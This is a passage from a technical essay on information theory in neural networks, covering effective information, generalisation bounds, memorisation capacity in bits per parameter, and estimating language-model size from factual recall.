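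The definition adds hypothetical Gaussian noise δ to the weights, with covariance βF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the weights. This is the noise their Gaussian code tolerates when the pre-distribution is very broad. If f_w(x) is the activation for input x, the effective information at level β is

$$I_{\mathrm{eff},\beta}(x;z) = I\big(x;\,f_{w+\delta}(x)\big)$$

A small example shows how effective information differs from ordinary mutual information. The input has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. One hidden unit computes w₁x₁ and another computes w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. The output is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on the first unit's value plus v times the second's, where v is fixed. The mutual information between the second unit and x₂ is 1 bit, whatever the value of v. The Fisher information for w₂ is v², so the noise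 on w₂ has a standard deviation of √β/v. The table gives the effective information about x₂ in the second unit, in bits.

| v | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.01 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When v is 0, the output does not depend on the second unit, and the effective information is zero for every β. The new definition improves on ordinary mutual information, which cannot distinguish a unit that affects the output from one that does not. When the network uses x₂ a little, the effective information depends on β. At v = 0.1, varying β alone gives values from almost zero to the full bit.

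### From curvature to effective information

Achille and colleagues then try to prove that lower Fisher information in the weights means less effective information in the activations. For small β, a change δ in the weights moves the activations by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. The noise in the activations therefore has covariance βJF⁻¹Jᵀ.

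The next step asks how well these noisy activations distinguish one input from a slightly different one. A second Fisher information matrix measures this. If G contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the input, and the noise is about the same for neighbouring inputs, the matrix is

$$F_{z|x} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,G^{\top}\big(JF^{-1}J^{\top}\big)^{-1}G$$

The published formula has JFJᵀ in the middle instead of (JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹. The proof derives the covariance correctly, but its last line uses the inverse covariance of the weights where it needs the inverse covariance of the activations. The published formula cannot be right in general. Doubling J doubles the noise in the activations, which should make inputs harder to distinguish, but the formula then gives four times as much information.

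The correction matters because researchers usually summarise F by its trace. Suppose one unit depends equally on two weights, with J = (1, 1) and G = β = 1.

| Curvatures of the two weights | Trace of F | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 101 | 101 | 0.99 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 20 | 30 | 30 | 6.67 |

From the first row to the third, the trace falls by 70% but the corrected information rises almost sevenfold, because the flatter weight tolerates more noise and that noise dominates the unit. A lower trace, such as small batches produce, therefore does not guarantee less effective information. Both formulas do give a lower value if the curvature falls in every direction and nothing else changes.

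The last step converts F_{z|x} into Shannon information, with k now the number of input dimensions:

$$I_{\mathrm{eff},\beta}(x;z) \approx H(x) - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac12\ln\frac{(2\pi e)^k}{|F_{z|x}|}\right]$$

This approximation assumes that the noisy activations almost identify the input, which is the opposite of what a minimal representation should do. It also fails for any layer with fewer units than the input has dimensions, because the determinant is then zero and the formula gives minus infinity. For example, the last layer of Kleinman and colleagues' ResNet-18 has 512 units, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers.

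The qualitative claim holds without this formula when the noise in the activations is the same for all inputs, J and f stay fixed, and the small-noise approximation holds. Lowering the curvature in every direction then widens the noise, which is equivalent to adding more independent noise. By the data processing inequality, this cannot raise the effective information. The approximation breaks down as F approaches zero, because the tolerated noise grows without limit.

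### How far the reply succeeds

Appealing to effective information answers the reconstruction objection by changing the original claim, which was that the activations contain little information about nuisances. The revised claim is that a certain disturbance of the weights would destroy whatever information about nuisances the activations do contain. Being able to read a colour from AlexNet's last layer is a counterexample to the original claim but not necessarily to the revised one.

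The revised claim depends heavily on β. As β approaches zero, the noise disappears and effective information reduces to ordinary mutual information, with the same degeneracy. If β is large, the noise may spoil the predictions. To a quadratic approximation, each direction with nonzero curvature adds β/2 nats to the average divergence between the old and new outputs, however steep or flat it is. With a million such directions, even β = 0.000001 adds half a nat per input. If the perturbed activations predict the label less well than the input does, they are not sufficient, and the theorem about minimality and invariance does not apply to them.

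Achille and colleagues' claim that the classifier "has no access" to the information the noise removes is too strong for features the network uses weakly. In the small example with v = 0.1 and β = 1, nearly all the effective information about x₂ is gone, but changing x₂ from −1 to 1 still moves the centre of the output by 0.2. The example does not show whether such small influences matter for explaining a particular answer.

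The paper's experiments measure information in the weights, but not effective information in the activations of a deep network. A direct test would add noise with covariance βF⁻¹ to a trained classifier's weights, choosing β so that accuracy hardly changes, and then train a decoder on activations from many perturbed copies. If the decoder could still recover the colours and positions that Dosovitskiy and Brox found, those features would count as effective information at that β, and the representation would not be invariant even in the revised sense.

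## Whether stored information accounts for generalisation

The argument that few bits in the weights lead to invariant activations has several gaps, but a more direct argument connects the weights to test error. If a learner's output depends little on which training set it received, the training examples relate to that output almost as unseen examples do, so the learner must do about as well on new data as on the training data. In the extreme case, where someone fixes the weights before seeing any data, the expected training and test losses are equal.

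### Two exact forms of the argument

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, compare two ways of pairing weights with data. In one, the weights w come with the training set D that produced them, and the average loss on D is the training loss. In the other, the same weights come with an unrelated dataset of the same size, and the average loss is the test loss. The KL divergence between the two kinds of pair is I(w;D), and if it is small, the expected loss cannot differ much between them. This gives

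$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(w;D)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, the information is in nats, and the average is over training sets and the randomness of training. The constant σ limits how much the loss varies between examples when the weights are fixed. For a loss between a and b, σ = (b − a)/2 always works, so σ = 1/2 for an error rate and the bound becomes √(I(w;D)/(2n)).

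If the weights hold 5,000 nats about 50,000 training examples, the bound on the expected generalisation gap is 0.22. If they hold 2.30 nats per example, enough to store a random label in ten classes, the total is 115,000 nats and the bound is 1.07, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that the bound is also vacuous for deterministic training with continuous data and weights, where the information is infinite.

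PAC-Bayes bounds replace I(w;D) with KL(Q‖P), where the researcher fixes P before seeing the data and may choose any Q afterwards. They can therefore apply to a single training set. One version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$kl(\hat e\,\|\,e) \le \frac{KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}$$

Here ê is the average training error of networks with weights drawn from Q, and e is their expected error on new data. The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities ê and e.

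Achille and Soatto use another version, for the expected test loss averaged over training sets:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}] \le \frac{1}{n\left(1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)}\Big(H_{p,q}(\mathbf y|\mathbf x,w)+\lambda L_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_D\,KL(Q\,\|\,P)\Big),\qquad \lambda>\tfrac12$$

The bracket is their penalised training loss with β = λL_max, where L_max is the largest possible loss on one example. They suggest clipping the loss at chance level, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes. The theorem then allows only values of β above 1.15, which exceed the threshold of 1 for memorising random labels. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives both PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds from a single inequality.

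Both kinds of bound can count information that never affects a prediction, since weights may hold facts about the training set without using them, as *On information captured by neural networks* notes. Suppose a network copies its first training image, worth 10,000 nats, into spare weights with no influence on the output. If the weights otherwise hold nothing, Xu and Raginsky's bound rises from 0 to 0.32 with 50,000 examples, although every prediction stays the same. A version by Bu and colleagues, restated in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024), takes the square root separately for each example z_i and averages the results:

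$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2\, I(w;z_i)}$$

The copied image now contributes only 0.0014. But if the network copies every image, this version is vacuous too.

### Bounds for trained networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what they believed were the first error bounds below 100% for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. The task was to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images. They trained each network in the ordinary way, then added Gaussian noise to its weights and adjusted the noise's centre and width to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior P on the network's random initial weights.

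| Labels and hidden layers | Parameters | KL divergence, nats | Test error with noisy weights | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, one layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| True, two layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| Random, one layer of 600 units | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | over 100% |

The larger of the two networks trained on true labels has five times as many parameters, but its KL divergence is only two-thirds higher. With random labels, the KL divergence is about 3.7 nats per image, although a binary label contains only 0.69 nats. The optimisation did not find a better Q that does not fit the random labels and has a KL divergence near zero and a training error near 50%.

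These bounds apply to the noisy networks, not to the original ones, whose test error was 1.8% or less. They are also much looser than the bound of about 3% obtained from held-out images. They are therefore interesting as an explanation, because they show that ordinary training ended near a large region where nearly all settings of the weights work well. This is the precise sense in which flat minima can imply generalisation. Dziugaite and Roy do not explain why stochastic gradient descent finds such regions.

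Bounds for language models usually concern the loss per token, and a bound is non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. The bounds in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) depend on how many features a model uses from a learned dictionary, rather than on its number of parameters. The paper reports the following results, in bits.

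| Model | Measured loss | Bound, 32,000 calibration samples | Bound, 200,000 calibration samples | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 15.42 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A loss of 7.37 bits corresponds to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens, while the best bound for GPT-2 Small corresponds to choosing among about 29,000. The bound is therefore non-vacuous but explains little of what the model has learned.

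Other bounds apply to compressed copies of a model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that a well-known bound for LLaMA2 applies to a version with its weights reduced to 2 bits each and may not hold for the original model.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) also suggest that such bounds should improve with scale. They study models trained with the most efficient balance between model size and data. Their bound depends on the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss, and the error from storing the weights at a fixed number of bits. As these models grow, the number of parameters per token stays constant while the loss variance and storage error fall, so the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks. They attribute the fall in storage error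 to the rate at which models take in new information growing more slowly than their capacity.

Bounds are easier to tighten when training changes only a small part of the system. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of prompts tuned on a few examples while the language model stays fixed. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most 216 nats, so with 1,000 examples Xu and Raginsky's bound on the generalisation gap is 0.33. The paper recommends a more informative P, which gives plausible prompts shorter codes. If the chosen prompt took 60 nats to encode, the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound would be about 0.17, leaving out the small term for δ. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concerns such bounds for models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

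### Learning that needs a lot of information

A small amount of stored information is enough for a small gap, but a small gap does not require it. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves this for stochastic convex optimisation, in which a learner picks d numbers to minimise the average of many bowl-shaped loss functions. Several standard methods, including stochastic gradient descent, need a number of examples that does not depend on d. But suppose a learner comes within ε of the lowest expected loss on every such problem after n examples. Livni shows that on at least one problem its output must satisfy

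$$I(w;D) \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5 n^6}\right)$$

The symbol Ω̃ omits constants and logarithmic factors. For fixed n and ε, the information must grow in proportion to d, so a bound that depends on this information can become vacuous even when learning succeeds.

The proof uses a very easy problem, estimating an average. Each example z has d coordinates equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance between w and z. Suppose d is 1,000,000, the signs are fair coin flips, and the learner averages 100 examples. The expected training loss is 0.99 and the expected test loss is 1.01, so the gap is 0.02. But the output contains about 3 million nats of information about the examples, because each coordinate of the average contains about 3 nats, enough to determine how many of its 100 signs were positive. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so σ = 2 and the bound on the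 gap is about 490.

Part of this failure comes from the choice of σ. For fixed w, the contributions of the million coordinates mostly cancel, so the theorem also holds with σ = 2/√d. The bound is then 0.49 in any dimension, still about 25 times the true gap. The constants in Livni's theorem are also extremely small. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound in the proof guarantees one nat of information only once d reaches about 10³⁰. Livni's theorem describes how information scales, but does not estimate how much any real network holds.

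Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) examine several kinds of bound for gradient descent in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*. One kind uses conditional mutual information. To measure this, a researcher draws n pairs of examples, flips a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set, and measures how much the weights reveal about the coin flips to someone who has seen all the pairs. The result is always finite because it can never exceed 0.69 nats per pair. Conditional mutual information gives the best possible rates for standard binary classification. But Haghifam and colleagues prove that neither it, ordinary mutual information nor PAC-Bayes bounds give the best possible rates for gradient descent in convex optimisation.

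They also prove that adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not solve the problem, because enough noise to remove the information about the training set raises the loss too much, and less noise leaves too much of that information. They take this as a reason to doubt noisy stand-ins for deep networks as well. However, they constructed their problems as worst cases, and noisy methods have produced non-vacuous bounds for real image classifiers. The theorems rule out small stored information as a general explanation of why gradient methods generalise, but they do not show that information bounds must fail for real networks.

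### When memorising improves test accuracy

Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some learners need to memorise because natural data has a long tail of kinds of example that are individually rare but common in total. If an example is the only one of its kind in the training set, the learner can't tell whether it is an outlier or belongs to a rare kind that will turn up again. Storing its label helps if the kind does turn up again.

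Suppose half of all examples follow a simple rule. The other half belong to 25,000 rare kinds, each with probability 1/50,000 and an arbitrary label from ten classes. The training set has 50,000 examples, so about 37% of the rare kinds never appear in it and another 37% appear exactly once. The table compares three learners that all know the rule and guess the label of any rare kind for which they have not stored one.

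| Rare kinds stored | Training error | Test error | Gap | Information, nats | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that occur | 0% | 16.6% | 16.6 points | 16,400 | 41 points |
| Those seen at least twice | 16.6% | 33.1% | 16.6 points | 14,400 | 38 points |
| None | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and Raginsky's bound takes the population and its labels as given, so the stored information here is only about which rare kinds appeared in training. The learner that stores nothing has no generalisation gap, but it has the highest test error. Ignoring the kinds seen only once reduces the stored information without changing the gap, but doubles the test error.

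Storing the useful label of a kind of example seen once changes Achille and Soatto's penalised loss exactly as storing a random label does, so a β above 1 discourages both.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in image classifiers. They counted a training example as memorised if including it made a network much more likely to label it correctly. They estimated this by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and comparing those that had seen the example with those that had not. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, removing memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random examples. Some memorised images helped the network classify a closely matching image in the test set, which supports Feldman's explanation, but others were ambiguous or mislabelled.

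In *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) prove that a learner may have to store much more than labels. In one of their tasks, each example is a long string of bits, with some positions fixed for its kind and the rest random. A learner that has seen only one example of a kind doesn't know which positions are fixed, so it must keep nearly the whole string to recognise another, even though most of those bits turn out to be irrelevant. Every sufficiently accurate learner on this task must store information proportional to the number of examples times their length, so when the strings are long, Xu and Raginsky's bound is vacuous for all such learners.

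### Adding the activations back

The original bottleneck claim concerned activations, and in 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured a bound on the gap that depends on them alone:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)}+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This holds only if the encoder, the part of the network that computes Z, does not depend on the training data. Suppose labels are fair coin flips, and the encoder outputs the memorised label for each training image and 0 for every other image. Z carries at most 1 bit about the input, so with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives less than 0.01, but the training error is 0 and the test error is 50%. The encoder has memorised the labels even though its activations are highly compressed.

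Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, fix this by counting both kinds of information. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms, their bound for a layer Z with encoder φ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z|Y)+I(\phi;D)}{n}}$$

The first term is the information the activations carry about the input beyond its label, and the second is the information the encoder carries about the training set. In later layers, the first term tends to be smaller, but the second tends to be larger because the encoder includes more of the network. The theorem allows the bound to use the layer with the lowest total. At the output layer, the bound needs only the second term and becomes one based on the information in the weights.

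The result restores part of the bottleneck claim, because compressing the activations tightens a valid bound on generalisation error, provided that the encoder does not store too much information about the training set. This bound grows with the square root of the information, whereas the conjectured one grows exponentially. The result does not show that training causes a compression phase, or that networks need one to generalise.

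It also offers a way to handle the arbitrary choice of bins. A researcher can measure the first term with binned activations if they add twice the largest change in loss that the binning could cause. Wider bins reduce the information but raise this correction. No similar correction exists for the second term, which Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated by fitting Gaussians to the weights.

The table shows how these quantities correlate with the gap between training and test loss across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Rank correlation uses only the order of the networks, while linear correlation also depends on the size of the differences between them.

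| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Activations, lowest layer value | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Weights of the whole network | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Activations plus encoder, lowest layer total | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Adding the encoder hardly improves on the best rank correlation from activations alone, but it clearly improves the linear correlation. How one combines layers matters as much as the choice of quantity. Averaging the combined measure over layers, instead of taking the lowest total as the theorem prescribes, reduces its rank correlation to 0.44.

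## Memory capacity in bits per parameter

The bounds in the previous section limit test error. Someone with a trained language model may have a more direct question: how much of its training text do the weights hold, and how much could they hold? Morris and colleagues offer a way to measure both, in a paper that appeared at a 2026 conference under the slightly changed title *How much can language models memorize?*

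### Separating memorisation from generalisation

A model trained on English can compress English sentences it has never seen, so a short code for a sentence does not show that the model has memorised it. Morris and colleagues therefore split what the weights know about the training data into two parts. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset, and generalisation is information about the process that produced it. With θ for the data distribution, as before, the split is

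$$I(w;D) = \underbrace{I(w;D|\theta)}_{\text{unintended memorisation}} + \underbrace{I(w;\theta)}_{\text{generalisation}}$$

The first term equals H(D|θ) − H(D|w,θ), which is the information the weights add about the dataset once the distribution is known. In the earlier toy example with one rule and two coin flips, the network that stored everything held 3 bits. The rule accounts for 1 bit of generalisation and the coin flips for 2 bits of unintended memorisation.

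For a single model and a single text, code lengths replace these entropies. In principle, the unintended memorisation of a text x is the number of bits that the trained model saves in the shortest possible description of x, for someone who already has a reference model of the general data. Nobody can compute shortest descriptions, so the codes defined by the two models stand in for them. If the reference gives the text probability q(x) and the trained model gives it p(x), the estimate is

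$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; -\log_2 q(x) + \log_2 p(x)\big)$$

The estimate is never negative, because someone with both models would use whichever gives the shorter code. Suppose a training document contains a random ten-digit phone number. The reference model needs 33 bits to encode the number, because it can't predict random digits better than chance. If the trained model needs only 3 bits, it has memorised 30 bits of information about the number. A proverb that takes 8 bits under both models adds nothing to the estimate of unintended memorisation, even if the trained model can reproduce it perfectly.

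For ordinary text, measured memorisation depends heavily on the choice of reference model. A weak reference makes general knowledge of English look like memorisation, while one trained on the same document hides memorisation. The capacity measurement avoids this problem by using data whose distribution is known exactly.

### Filling models with random strings

1. Generate strings of tokens, choosing each token uniformly at random and independently of the others. A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.
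2. Train a transformer on a set of these strings for a long time.
3. For each string, subtract its code length under the trained model from 704 bits, counting any negative result as zero, and add up the results.
4. Repeat with larger datasets until the total stops growing. The largest total is the model's capacity.

The strings are independent, so the model has nothing to generalise and can compress them only by storing information about them. For example, a model with 100,000 parameters and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter could hold 360,000 bits, or about 511 complete strings. Trained on 5,000 strings, it would still hold about 360,000 bits, but only 72 bits per string on average.

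Across their experiments, Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the estimate only from about 3.5 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits were not used to store the training strings.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model can store 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. Its weights take up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

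### Ordinary text and membership inference

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until their capacity is full. With more data, unintended memorisation falls and the models begin to generalise. One explanation is that a model with few bits of capacity per document can lower its loss further by learning patterns that many documents share.

They call this change "grokking", a word that usually means delayed generalisation, where a network fits its training set long before it does well on new examples. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* shows that a network can generalise without filling its capacity. Its small transformers learned to divide numbers modulo a prime. With the prime 107, memorising the training labels takes about 38,000 bits. A network with 137,000 parameters has an estimated capacity of about 107,000 bits, yet in at least one of ten runs it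 generalised with no delay. The paper finds that delayed generalisation begins roughly at the model size where memorising becomes faster than learning the rule, so a network with room to memorise may still learn the rule first.

Capacity also limits membership inference, guessing whether a particular text was in the training set. The simplest method is to guess that the text was included if the model's loss on it is unusually low. Morris and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which the success of these guesses depends on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of its dataset. With little data, the guesses are nearly always right, but their accuracy falls towards chance as the dataset grows.

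A model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens and spread those bits evenly across them, a 1,000-token document would get about 2 bits. Such a document's code length is thousands of bits and varies widely between documents, so a 2-bit reduction would be undetectable. But 2 bits is an average, and a model can still store a repeated or unusual passage word for word, as OLMo-2 did with the passages that Merullo and colleagues tested.

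### Why other estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of random strings. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-string method to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. An adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix, and the adapter's rank is the width of those thin matrices.

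| Study | What was stored | What was trained | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Whole model, from scratch | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | Whole pretrained model, 2.2 million parameters | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | Adapters on the same model | 2.0–3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
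| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | Whole model | 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | One random label per example | Whole model | 0.78–0.83 |

Allen-Zhu and Li represent a fact as a triple, such as a country, the word "capital" and the name of a city. A model that knows which of 200 cities belongs in the last place has stored 7.6 bits. This count leaves out whatever the weights hold about the wording of the sentences. The model can also use these facts flexibly in later tasks, whereas the random-string test only requires it to predict a string in its original order. Both differences could help explain why the figure is 2 bits per parameter instead of 3.6, though no experiment in either paper isolates them. Models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Reducing the weights to 8 bits each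 after training left the figure at 2.

The grokking study counts even less of what its models must store. Each example has four random input tokens and one random label, and the study counts only the label, at 6.8 bits. The model must also tell the inputs apart to retrieve the label, but the information needed for this is not counted. For random strings, by contrast, the count includes the tokens that help the model identify the string. The training procedure also discouraged storage through dropout and a strong penalty on large weights. The models in the capacity test were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. The table gives a range because a line fitted to the results yields 0.78 if it may have an intercept and 0.83 if it must pass through zero.

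The frozen model lowers the measured capacity of a LoRA adapter. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, needs 1,068 bits on average to encode a 704-bit random string, because it assigns higher probability to ordinary text. An adapter must remove this 364-bit excess before any memorisation is counted. Capacity also depends on which layers the adapter is placed in. On the 2.2-million-parameter model, adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers but 2.03 in the attention layers.

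In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, a detail of the set-up could be mistaken for a limit on storage. An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model, because the random model's output scores were too small for any token to get a probability above about 2%. When they added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter on the random model stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the 2.96 on the pretrained one. The initial gap therefore doesn't show that adapters need the features a model learns in pretraining.

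Training length affects every figure in the table, and stopping earlier gives a lower measured capacity. In the tests on the small model, capacities measured after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% lower than those measured after 256,000. The rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 2.39 after 32,000 and 2.53 after 64,000, and was still improving. Tan and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds. The grokking study found that the time needed to memorise random labels grows exponentially with the share of capacity they take up. Its fitted formula gives about 37 passes over the data when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half.

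A capacity in bits per parameter is therefore the most that one training procedure stored in one kind of model. It is an upper limit for similar training runs, but a better procedure might exceed it.

### Capacity and actual contents

The ceiling is also a poor guide to what a model trained for an ordinary purpose has stored. Tan and colleagues tested this with a rank-4 adapter on an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B. The adapter has 2.2 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 4.4 million bits. They trained it on 2,000 three-digit additions using either supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answers, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that lets the model produce several answers and rewards the correct ones.

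They then measured how many more bits the adapter saved on the training answers than on 2,000 new ones, and subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and GRPO about 57, although both reached about 94% accuracy or slightly better. The supervised figure is about 0.1 bits per example and 0.004% of the estimated capacity. Most of these answers follow from a rule the model had already learned, so there was little need to store them.

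Spare capacity doesn't guarantee storage, even when the data follow no rule. In a second task, Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers, of 26.4 bits each, among the training answers. After three passes over the data, supervised fine-tuning had stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. The adapter had room for all the identifiers many times over, so storage was limited by repetition rather than capacity. GRPO stored none of these bits, because the model never produced a correct identifier and so never received a reward for one.

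Pre-training on general text may have a similar limit. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) predicts how well models above 1 billion parameters will answer factual questions. The measure it uses for this needs no additional training. The paper finds diminishing returns from both more data and larger models.

### Guessing a model's size from the facts it knows

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the number of parameters in their models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) proposes estimating this number from the obscure facts a model can recall. Better training may let a small model reason as well as an older, larger one, but the founding year of an obscure museum can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model has to store it. If the plausible range covers 500 years, storing the year takes about 9 bits.

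Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. He then tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and he uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2.

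Li presents the method as an application of capacity, since storing a given number of facts requires a minimum number of parameters, but this minimum is far too low to be useful. At 2 bits per parameter, a model could store all 1,311 remaining answers in about 6,000 parameters, even if each answer took 9 bits. The questions are a sample of a much larger stock of equally obscure facts, and nobody has counted how many bits those facts contain. The estimates therefore come entirely from the fitted line, and would be the same whether the true capacity were 1 bit per parameter or 10.

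So the method depends on whether closed models turn parameters into correct answers at the same rate as the open ones. The line is shallow, so an error of 8 points in accuracy changes the estimated size by a factor of 3.2. Several of Li's own results show larger shifts that have nothing to do with size:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned step by step before answering. On Li's line, this makes the same weights look 12 times larger.
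- Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make it about 22 times smaller. But it declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model, and a refusal counts the same as not knowing.
- Nemotron-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored like a model with 490 billion.

Li accepts that estimates for models that often refuse are lower bounds. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A commenter on *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an independent review by Sturb and LawrenceC, suggests that developers may stop training models on very rare facts because those facts have little economic value. A large model trained this way would look smaller than it is.

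The assumption that facts do not compress holds up better. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as fast as scores on reasoning benchmarks, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month. Slower progress is still possible, because the 95% interval extends to 0.33 points a month, enough for a model to match one about 1.8 times its size from a year earlier.

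The estimates for the largest closed models also depend on extending the line beyond nearly all the open models. Li's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that its scoring code inflated the results of small models, which flattened the line, and that about a tenth of the questions were faulty. Revising the scoring and questions lowered the estimate to 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li warns that this interval is probably too narrow, because very few of the open models have more than a trillion parameters.

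## Whether a count of bits can explain a single inference

Knowing how many bits a language model's weights hold does not help explain why it gave a particular answer. An explanation has to identify what in the input led to the output and how the network processed it, in enough detail to predict the output for a changed input. For example, Merullo and colleagues' edited model added 20, 80 and 160 in a word problem and got 220 instead of 260. An explanation would trace how the model combined the three numbers and where it lost 40, and would predict its answer if the 80 were a 90.

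A general argument that no count of information can provide such an explanation has four premises:

1. The usual counts are averages over many inputs or training sets.
2. Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one re-encoding, so it does not determine what later layers compute.
3. A network need not use the information its activations contain.
4. Networks that work differently can have equal counts.

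### Averages and single inputs

I(X;T) is an average over inputs and I(w;D) is an average over training sets. An average may not describe any individual case. Kolchinsky and colleagues describe a representation that gives the correct label half of the time and a blank otherwise. It carries half a bit about the label on average, but on any one input it provides either the whole bit or nothing.

The average can be taken apart, however. For a single activation t and label y, the pointwise information is

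$$\log_2\frac{p(y|t)}{p(y)}$$

and its average over all pairs is I(T;Y). In the four-input example with a noisy label, the input 01 has label 0 with probability 0.8, while the two labels are equally common overall. If the representation keeps both digits and the label turns out to be 0, it has provided log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits about the label. If the label turns out to be 1, it has provided −1.32 bits, because the input pointed towards the wrong label. The average for this input is 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for the input 11.

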